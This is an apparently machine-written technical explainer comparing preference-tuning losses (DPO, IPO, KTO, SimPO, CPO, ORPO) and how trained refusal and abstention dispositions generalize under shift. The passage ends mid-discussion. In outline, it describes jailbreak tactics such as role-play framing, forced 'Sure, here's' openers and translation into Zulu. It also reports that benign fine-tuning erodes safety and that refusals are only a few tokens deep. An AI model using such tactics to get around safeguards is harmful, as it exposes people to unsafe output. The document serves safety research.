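# How the Choice of Preference Objective Affects Whether Trained Behavior Survives Distribution Shift

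## Trained dispositions and the kinds of distribution shift

A language model that has learned to refuse requests for help with cybercrime may or may not refuse to help with a violent assault. Its training examples covered hacking but not physical harm. A *distribution shift* is such a difference between a model's training data and the situations in which people test or use it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this shift from cybercrime to violence on models trained with several methods.

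Those methods differ mainly in their loss function, a formula that scores how badly a model does on an example. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower that score. Two loss functions can produce the same refusals on the training data but different responses on other inputs. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens or which loss functions best preserve the trained behavior on new inputs.

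### How training changes a model's responses

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Long responses have very small probabilities, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

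Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, such as a request for malware followed by a polite refusal. Training raises the probability of each token of the answer given the tokens before it. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, making the refusal more likely lowers the total probability of the other responses, but SFT does not specify which ones should become less likely.

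Preference training uses bad answers as well as good ones. It trains the model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. The pairs in the cybercrime test came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which annotators compared two responses for safety. These labels are relative, so the preferred response is safer than the other but isn't necessarily a refusal.

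Many preference methods also use a reference model, which is a frozen copy of a model, usually the one training starts from. It provides a baseline for measuring changes in probability. For example, if a refusal had a probability of 0.001 before training and now has a probability of 0.002, it is still rare but twice as likely as under the reference model.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one whole probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained model π and a reference model π_ref, on a prompt x, it is

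D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Suppose that only two responses exist, refusing and complying, and that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the trained model refuses with probability 0.9, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms); if the two models agree, it is zero. Each prompt has its own value, so a model can sit far from its reference on requests for malware and almost on top of it on requests for recipes.

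### Dispositions and their surface forms

*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) defines a disposition as "a stable behavioral tendency that manifests across diverse tasks", independent of accuracy on any one task. The word comes from psychology, where it means the underlying tendencies that shape how people respond in social situations (*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 2026).

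Training can teach a model the surface form of a disposition, such as a stock refusal phrase, a hedge or "let me reconsider", without the disposition itself. Sadasivan trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters on 1,085 examples meant to teach self-checking and the admission of uncertainty. The model picked up the phrases of self-correction, but when a scripted user told it that its first answer was wrong, it recovered in only 7.5% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the untrained version. An AI judge's scores at first showed a gain of 33.9 points on a test of appropriate uncertainty, because the judge's instructions led it to treat hedging phrases as evidence of good calibration. When both models were judged under the same conditions, the gain became a slight loss. Sadasivan tested no model above about 2.3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large models.

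Refusals in the larger chat models of 2024 were shallow in a related way. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training changed the outputs of Llama and Gemma models mostly in the first few tokens of a response, with much lower KL divergence at later tokens. Starting the response with a refusal was enough to make even a model without safety training look safe. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this shallowness to the way models generate text, in which each token has to fit the ones before it, and argues that this leaves models vulnerable to more than attacks on the opening words.

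*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) draws on Aristotle's account of character to argue that different dispositions can produce the same outputs under a given set of conditions. On prompts close to the training data, a model with the disposition and a model with only the phrase can behave alike, but they may behave differently when the conditions change. The paper recommends comparing the model with a control system that behaves identically in the original test but for a different reason, such as an instruction in the prompt instead of training.

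### Harmlessness and abstention

Much of the evidence concerns two dispositions. Harmlessness is the tendency not to assist with harmful requests. Abstention is the tendency not to give a definite answer when the answer is unknown or the question has none. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) gives the example of a user whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. The dose can't be calculated without the dog's weight. A good response points that out or asks for the weight, so abstaining does not require a flat "I don't know".

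Definitions of abstention vary. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) count every refusal to answer as abstention and sort the causes into the query, the model's knowledge and human values, with safety refusals under human values. They leave open whether abstention can be one general ability that spans tasks and domains. Later work offers some support for a common core. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between, for instance, harmful and harmless requests, then added that difference to the model's activity as it answered. Doing this for one cause of abstention also changed how often the model abstained for the other causes. This shows that abstention for different causes relies on some shared mechanisms inside the model, but not that training on one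 cause will improve the others.

Both dispositions need two measures, one for the behavior when it is wanted and one for the behavior when it is unwanted, which is called over-refusal. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, but it would also refuse to explain "How to kill a python process", an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) of a harmless programming question that contains alarming words. For abstention, Itai and colleagues built matched pairs of questions, where a model with the disposition abstains on one and answers the other. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, while the same question about the 2006 film has an answer. Another pair matches a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with one about who wrote an invented novel.

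Refusal of harmless prompts and harmful compliance with toxic ones need to be measured separately. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content for toxic ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and complied harmfully with 11.7% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. Defenses with similar resistance to attack can also differ in how often they make a model refuse harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two such defenses on a set of difficult but harmless prompts. The model refused 66% of them with one defense and 99% with the other, compared with 53% with no defense.

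Some researchers combine the two into an F1 score, as *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) does. The score combines recall (the share of harmful requests that the model refuses) with precision (the share of its refusals that are of harmful requests). Precision depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set, so F1 scores from test sets with different proportions are not comparable.

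### Four kinds of shift

"Generalization" in this literature covers at least four different changes, and a model can withstand one and fail under another.

A distribution shift may be a change of topic, as in the move from cybercrime to violence. For abstention, the equivalent is a new kind of unanswerable question. AbstentionBench sorts its questions into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. Across its models and datasets, performance ranged from near-perfect on a collection of known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset.

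A request can also change form while keeping its meaning. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines how small rewordings that preserve a request's intent can flip a model from accepting it to refusing it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that safety behavior learned in languages with plentiful training data often degrades in languages with little. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that training in English alone does not ensure safety in other languages, even when the harm categories are identical, and that transfer works better between related languages such as Polish and Czech.

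Jailbreaks differ from both of these because an adversary designs the prompts to defeat the behavior. The attacker may wrap the request in a role-play, or demand that the response begin with "Sure, here's". Attackers search for the prompts on which the model does worst, rather than the typical new prompts used in an ordinary test.

Further training on unrelated data changes the model, while the test prompts may be the same ones it handled well before. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that ordinary instruction data with no harmful intent could weaken the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety weakened unevenly, with malware and fraud among the more vulnerable categories. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), training on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of unsafe responses from near zero to as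 much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

Many studies combine several of these changes. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models further on material such as school mathematics and legal reasoning, then attacked them with five jailbreaks, one of which translates requests into Zulu. The average result across those attacks reflects further training, adversarial prompting and a change of language. It is a fair measure of overall vulnerability, but by itself it does not show which of these changes a loss function helped with.

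### Measures and their pitfalls

| Measure | What it counts | Desirable value |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of prompts that the model declines | High on harmful prompts, low on harmless ones |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless or answerable prompts that the model declines | Low |
| Safety score | Share of responses that a moderation system does not flag as unsafe | High |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the attack worked | Low |
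| Abstention recall | Share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains | High |
| Generalization gap | Score in the training domain minus score in a new domain | Near zero, provided both scores are high |

Studies that test new topics tend to report a safety score or abstention recall along with the gap. A safety score differs from a refusal rate because it also counts harmless but useless replies as passes. Studies of jailbreaks and further training mostly report attack success.

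Attack success is easy to misread. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it depends on the number of tries. If a single response to some request has a 1% chance of being harmful, an attacker who samples 392 responses has a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful response. The paper examines a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries per request and the other one try. The choice of requests also matters, since a published set of "harmful" prompts included a question about tips for using adult dating apps.

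Judges also introduce errors. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the time on each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, the measured rates average 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. This matters when comparing loss functions, which can leave models with different habits of length and phrasing. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, which is accurate enough for measuring large differences but may not be for small ones. Giving each response a single label can also hide mixed behavior. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that the accompanying image could not answer, and 33.2% of one fine-tuned model's responses combined refusal language with an attempt at an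 answer. They also separate refusals that cite the missing evidence from safety refusals and refusals without a clear reason, since a refusal alone does not prove that the model detected the gap in the evidence.

Sample size limits all of these measures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats the standard warning that small evaluations give wide confidence intervals. For example, a model that gives no harmful responses to 100 independent prompts could still have a true harmful-response rate of about 3%.

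The generalization gap needs care for a different reason, which two invented methods make plain:

- Method A scores 90 in the training domain and 58 in the new one, a gap of 32.
- Method B scores 62 in the training domain and 58 in the new one, a gap of 4.

B has a much smaller gap than A only because A does better in the training domain; the two do equally well in the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues report a nearly identical case for summaries. They trained models on Reddit posts, used news articles as the new domain, and measured the percentage of outputs that an AI judge preferred to a human-written summary. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, scored 89.87 on Reddit and 58.09 on news. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains on the model's own sampled outputs, scored 62.57 on Reddit and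 58.78 on news. Karouzos and colleagues interpret DPO's larger gap as over-specialization, and DPO did outscore GRPO only on Reddit. But before any of this training, the same base model already scored 29 points lower on news (15.96) than on Reddit (44.97), so most of DPO's gap of nearly 32 points may reflect the difficulty of the news articles.

A small gap can also mislead. When Karouzos and colleagues moved models from engineering to cooking questions, the gaps were close to zero, partly because the judge accepted cooking advice written like an engineer's. A second judge, told to penalize answers in the wrong style, lowered the cooking score of the DPO model trained only on engineering questions from 61.45 to 57.62.

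## The training objectives and what each one rewards

DPO is one of several losses that learn from a fixed set of labeled responses. Researchers often compare it with SFT, IPO, KTO, SimPO, CPO and ORPO. Each of these seven losses is computed from the probabilities that one or two models assign to the labeled responses, so one preference pair is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose that a user asks for malware. The preferred response is a refusal of 10 tokens, and the dispreferred response is a compliant answer of 40 tokens. Invented log-probabilities for the two, summed over their tokens, might look like this:

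| | Refusal (10 tokens) | Compliant answer (40 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −12 | −30 |
| Trained model | −11 | −33 |
| Change | +1 | −3 |

Training made the refusal about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the compliant answer about one-twentieth as likely. The compliant answer has the lower log-probability under both models partly because it is longer.

The formulas share some notation:

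- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred ("winning") response and y_l the dispreferred ("losing") response.
- π(y|x) is the probability of response y under the trained model, and π_ref(y|x) its probability under the reference model.
- |y| is the number of tokens in y.
- Δ(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) is the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model, here +1 for the refusal and −3 for the compliant answer.
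- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0.

Each formula gives the loss for one example, and training lowers the average over the dataset.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the good response:

L_SFT = −log π(y_w|x).

It has fallen from 12 to 11 for the refusal. The compliant answer does not appear in the formula, so its probability can rise or fall. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset and found that the dispreferred responses also became more likely. Both kinds of response are plausible dialogue, and SFT makes plausible dialogue more likely without penalizing the dispreferred responses. The preference losses add that penalty in different ways.

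### From a KL penalty to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict how good a response is. It then trains the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward r(x, y), minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

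maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the trained model's own responses. The reference model enters the derivation through this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data, and the penalty keeps the language model near them. It also preserves some variety in the responses. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

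For any given reward, this problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model, π_opt, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the new probabilities add up to one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof. Dividing the objective by β gives, for each prompt, log Z(x) − D_KL(π ‖ π_opt), where π is the trained model. Z(x) does not depend on π, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which means that π equals π_opt.

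For example, suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses, a refusal with a reward of 1 and a compliant answer with a reward of 0. The model that maximizes the objective refuses with a probability of 0.73 if β is 1, and 0.99995 if β is 0.1.

With a real language model the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible text, which makes it too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

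r(x, y) = β · log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), so only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. The remaining terms need only the probabilities of two known responses. Putting the model in training in the place of π_opt, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice, gives the DPO loss:

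L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

or, in the shorter notation, −log σ(β[Δ(y_w) − Δ(y_l)]). The quantity β · Δ(y) takes the place of the reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

The expression inside σ is the margin. For the malware pair with β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4 and the loss is 0.513. The two models are usually identical at the start of training, so every pair then has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

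Each training step pushes log π(y_w|x) up and log π(y_l|x) down, with a weight that falls as the margin grows. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.40 at 0.4 and 0.02 at 4, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

The reference model is normally the SFT model from which DPO starts. Public preference datasets often contain responses from another model that the developer cannot access. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which brings the reference model closer to the model that produced the data.

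DPO's loss doesn't contain the KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the derivation builds the penalty into the form of the optimal model, and that nothing enforces it during training.

### IPO and the fixed target

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is, because the Bradley–Terry model can express a 100% preference only as an infinite difference in reward. If everyone prefers a refusal to a compliant answer, the optimal model gives the compliant answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that unanimous preferences are common in practical datasets. Even if only 80% of people would prefer one response, a dataset with one or two judgments per pair may well record unanimous agreement.

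Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss with a fixed target:

L_IPO = (Δ(y_w) − Δ(y_l) − 1/(2τ))².

The coefficient τ has the same role as β in DPO. A larger τ means a smaller target, which keeps the trained model closer to the reference. (The original version also multiplies the loss by τ, which does not change where the minimum lies.) With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. The malware pair has a difference of 4, so its loss is 1. A difference of 6 would give the same loss, because IPO penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short of it.

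When two responses are equally likely and preferences are unanimous, the optimal model under IPO picks the preferred response with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.993 for τ = 0.1 and 0.62 for τ = 1. Under DPO, the optimal probability is 1 for any setting.

IPO's target is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the loss to show that the trained model's log-ratio, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), should equal the reference model's log-ratio plus 1/(2τ). In the malware example, the reference log-ratio is 18, so the target is 23, and the trained model has reached 22. If the reference model had instead favored the compliant answer, with a log-ratio of −8, the target would be −3, and a model with a perfect IPO loss would still give the compliant answer about 20 times the probability of the refusal.

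Papers define IPO's coefficient β differently. Raheja and Pochhi multiply the log-ratios by β and set the target for their difference at 1, which is equivalent to a target of 1/β for the unscaled difference. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a target of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, the target is therefore 10 in the first paper and 5 in the second.

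### KTO and single labels

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) does without pairs. Each example is a single response with a label, desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based the loss on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss has one form for each label:

desirable: L_KTO = λ_D · [1 − σ(β(Δ(y) − z₀))]

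undesirable: L_KTO = λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − Δ(y)))]

λ_D and λ_U are the weights of the two labels, both 1 by default. DPO compares the preferred response with the dispreferred one, while KTO compares each response with the average over everything the trained model might write. The reference point z₀ is therefore the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. If training raises the probability of desirable responses through a crude change to the model's general behavior, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve.

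Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averaging Δ over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. They allow z₀ = 0 if the model has already had SFT on the same desirable responses. With z₀ = 0 and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.475 for the refusal and 0.426 for the compliant answer.

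KTO's loss for an example lies between 0 and its weight λ and levels off at both ends, so a response with an extreme Δ in either direction has almost no effect on training. This protects the model from labeling errors, such as a harmful answer that is marked desirable but that the model has already made very unlikely. It can also make training ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

The weights matter for dispositions such as harmlessness. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. But for tasks where avoiding bad responses matters more, such as preventing toxic output, they suggest that undesirable examples might carry the greater total weight.

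### CPO and SimPO, which need no reference model

DPO, IPO and KTO need the reference model's probabilities during training, which takes extra memory and computing time. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO), Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) avoid this by assuming a uniform reference model, one that gives every response the same probability, so the two reference terms in DPO's loss cancel. To justify this, they prove that the simplified loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the DPO loss with an ideal reference model that perfectly matches the preferred data.

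They also added a supervised term, identical to the SFT loss, to keep the model close to the preferred responses:

L_CPO = −log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)) − log π(y_w|x).

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier losses with supervised terms, SLiC-HF and RRHF, which combine a ranking of responses with direct training on a good one. Xu and colleagues designed CPO for machine translation, where the dispreferred response was often a good translation with a small flaw.

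Without a reference model, response length strongly affects the margin. With β = 0.1, the malware pair has a margin of 0.1 × (−11 + 33) = 2.2 and a preference loss of only 0.105. Most of that margin comes from the difference in length, and the margin was already 1.8 under the reference model's probabilities. The pair's weight in the preference term is 0.10, compared with 0.40 in DPO, so the preference term contributes little to what the model learns from this refusal. The supervised term adds 11, which is most of the loss. A long refusal paired with a short compliant answer could have the opposite problem, starting with a negative margin and a large weight.

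SimPO (simple preference optimization) corrects for length by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens. Its formula, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ).

In SimPO, γ is the target margin. β only scales the scores, since there is no reference model to stay close to, so it isn't comparable with a DPO setting of 0.1. Meng and colleagues recommend 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ.

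SimPO ranks the malware pair wrongly, because the refusal has an average log-probability of −11/10 = −1.10 per token and the compliant answer has −33/40 = −0.825. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is 1.74. Training has still reduced it from 2.04, the loss under the reference model's probabilities.

Meng and colleagues chose the average because it is close to the quantity that guides a model as it generates text. They found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. In the malware pair, for example, the DPO margin is positive even though the rejected response has the higher average.

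The model's refusal rate depends on the total probability of all refusals and of all compliant answers, which neither measure gives. The refusal, as a complete text, is billions of times as likely as this particular compliant answer, but there are far more possible 40-token answers than 10-token refusals.

SimPO's loss is 0.693 when the difference between the scores equals γ and keeps falling as the difference grows, whereas IPO's loss rises again beyond its target. SimPO also has no KL penalty or supervised term. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models to preserve the model's existing knowledge. They report that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed low in their experiments.

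### ORPO and the odds ratio

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Hong and colleagues applied it directly to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as assistants. It starts from a per-token probability,

P(y) = exp( (1/|y|) log π(y|x) ),

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens. The odds of a response are P(y)/(1 − P(y)), and the loss is

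L_ORPO = −log P(y_w) − λ · log σ( log[odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)] ).

The ORPO loss is the sum of two terms. The first is a supervised loss averaged over the tokens, and the second compares the odds of the two responses, weighted by λ. Hong and colleagues used λ values of 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models, so the supervised term usually makes up most of the loss.

For the malware pair, P is 0.333 for the refusal and 0.438 for the compliant answer. The odds are 0.499 and 0.780, and the logarithm of their ratio is −0.447, so ORPO ranks the pair wrongly for the same reason SimPO does. The odds part of the loss is 0.941. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 1.10 + 0.094, or about 1.19.

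Averaging over tokens also makes the odds differ noticeably from the probabilities. Without it, P would be the probability of the whole refusal, about 0.00002, so 1 − P would be almost exactly 1 and the odds ratio would nearly equal the ratio of the probabilities.

Using odds also multiplies the gradient for each response by 1/(1 − P), which is 1.50 for the refusal and 1.78 for the compliant answer. This factor grows with the probability P, although Hong and colleagues describe it as amplifying the gradient when the probability is low. Here it strengthens the downward push on the compliant answer.

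### When both responses become less likely

If the log-probabilities of both responses now fall by 5, to −16 for the refusal and −38 for the compliant answer, the refusal becomes about 148 times less likely. But Δ also falls by 5 for both responses, so the difference between them is still 4 and the DPO and IPO losses do not change.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO control the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from the reference model.

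| Objective | Loss before the fall | Loss after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11 | 16 |
| DPO (β = 0.1) | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| IPO (τ = 0.1) | 1 | 1 |
| KTO, sum for both responses (β = 0.1, z₀ = 0) | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) | 1.74 | 2.40 |
| CPO (β = 0.1) | 11.1 | 16.1 |
| ORPO (λ = 0.1) | 1.19 | 1.73 |

CPO's preference term stays at 0.105, and its supervised term accounts for the whole increase. In ORPO, the supervised term accounts for 0.50 of the 0.53 increase.

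KTO's total loss hardly changes because the loss for the refusal rises from 0.475 to 0.599 while the loss for the compliant answer falls from 0.426 to 0.310. For simplicity, this calculation holds the reference point z₀ at zero, though it could also change in a real run.

SimPO's loss rises because the responses differ in length. When each response's total log-probability falls by 5, the average per token falls by 0.5 for the refusal but only 0.125 for the longer answer. If both responses had 10 tokens, the two falls would cancel and SimPO's loss would stay the same, as DPO's does. SimPO therefore doesn't generally protect against both probabilities falling.

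The preference loss can improve while the refusal becomes less likely. If the refusal's log-probability falls by 5 and the compliant answer's by 6, the difference in Δ becomes exactly 5. IPO's loss drops to zero and DPO's drops from 0.513 to 0.474, although the refusal is now about 55 times less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability must go to other responses, but neither loss specifies which ones, so they might be refusals in different words or harmful answers that do not appear in the dataset.

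Researchers call this pattern likelihood displacement, and it occurs in real training runs. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that too high a learning rate tends to lower the probabilities of both desirable and undesirable responses.

A supervised term penalizes a fall in a response's probability, but only for responses in the training data. Its effect on refusals of other requests depends on how the model generalizes from those examples.

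### The components side by side

The objectives differ in at least six components:

| Objective | Reference model | Supervised term | Length normalization | Labels | Margin | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | The whole loss | Varies | Good responses only | None | Base model |
| DPO | Yes | No | No | Pairs | Unbounded | SFT model |
| IPO | Yes | No | No | Pairs | Bounded by a fixed target | SFT model |
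| KTO | Yes | No | No | Single | No pair margin; the loss levels off at both ends | SFT model, sometimes a base model |
| SimPO | No | No | Yes | Pairs | Unbounded, with a minimum target | SFT model |
| CPO | No | Yes | No | Pairs | Unbounded | SFT model |
| ORPO | No | Yes | Yes | Pairs | Unbounded | Base model |

DPO and IPO differ only in the shape of the loss, so comparing them comes close to isolating one component. Most other comparisons between named methods vary several components at once. Switching from DPO to ORPO removes the reference model, adds a supervised term, averages over tokens, replaces probabilities with odds and often skips the SFT stage. If the ORPO model then refused more reliably in a new domain, any of these changes could be the reason. Even two similar methods can differ in more than one way. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that CPO and ORPO both have a supervised term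 and no reference model, but that ORPO also normalizes for length and uses odds.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate may therefore favor one of them, but if each is tuned separately, the learning rate varies along with the loss.

Experiments that change one component at a time are more informative. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CPO scored 85.74 and DPO 82.07 on an automatic measure of translation quality for translations out of English. CPO both drops the reference model and adds a supervised term, so that result alone does not show which change helped. But adding the supervised term to DPO also improved it significantly, and CPO did worse when either of its two terms was removed, so the supervised term probably explains part of the gain.

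Ethayarajh and colleagues removed or changed components of KTO in the same way, using one model and one dataset, and tested the results on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The full version scored 53.5. The score fell to 49.5 without the reference point z₀ and to 47.5 without the reference model (with λ_D raised to 1.75). Changing the shape of the loss lowered the score further. A version that, like DPO's loss, does not level off for badly ranked examples scored 42.5, and one that does not level off at either end scored 42.0. DPO scored 40.0. The shape of the loss therefore mattered more here than the reference model, and the same was true on a second benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks. Neither benchmark measures refusals or abstention, where the relative importance of the components may differ.

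The starting point can also vary independently of the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. DPO without SFT produced much longer responses, in which the model rambled and invented entire conversations. Karouzos and colleagues trained DPO, KTO and ORPO models both with and without a preceding SFT stage, so the three losses can be compared from the same starting point. Gorbatovski and colleagues matched the methods more closely by giving ORPO a separate SFT stage and its own β.

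## Theory of what each objective constrains outside its data

DPO's derivation starts from a penalty on KL divergence, but the final loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. The penalty is an average over everything the trained model might write. To estimate it, a developer has to sample responses from the model during training and compare their probabilities under the trained and reference models. RLHF does this, but DPO never samples from the model, so a response that appears in no pair can become much more likely without changing the loss.

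Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a small example in an appendix. There are three possible responses, each with a probability of 1/3 under the reference model, and the dataset compares only the first two. The example concerns IPO, but DPO's loss depends on the same ratio between the two listed responses. Suppose that the first response is a refusal, the other two are different compliant answers, and the loss is lowest when the refusal is four times as likely as the first compliant answer. The following three models then have exactly the same loss:

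| Refusal | Listed compliant answer | Unlisted compliant answer | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The first model refuses 80% of the time and the last one refuses 8% of the time. Which of them training reaches depends on the starting point and on how the network's parameters link the three responses.

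### Near-unanimous preferences and IPO

Even for the listed responses, the penalty stops constraining DPO when preferences are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with no prompt and only three possible responses. In one dataset, the first response beat the other two and the second beat the third, with one comparison per pair. DPO moved all the probability to the first response at every regularization strength, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when regularization was strong.

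DPO pushes the probability of a response to zero if it never wins a comparison. Such responses are common in real datasets because most texts appear only once. Lowering the probability of a harmful response this far is desirable, but the parameter changes that do so can also affect the model's other responses.

RLHF is less prone to this problem because its reward model usually underfits the data. The rewards stay finite even when preferences are unanimous, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training early can replace some of it.

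IPO's fixed target restores a limit, but only on the gap between the two responses in each preference pair. In the original paper, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left tests on language models to future work.

### Coverage of the responses a model might produce

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyze the unlisted responses through coverage, which describes how well the data represent what a model might write. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from the reference model. Global coverage then means that some constant C satisfies

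π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every model π that training could produce, every training prompt and every response.

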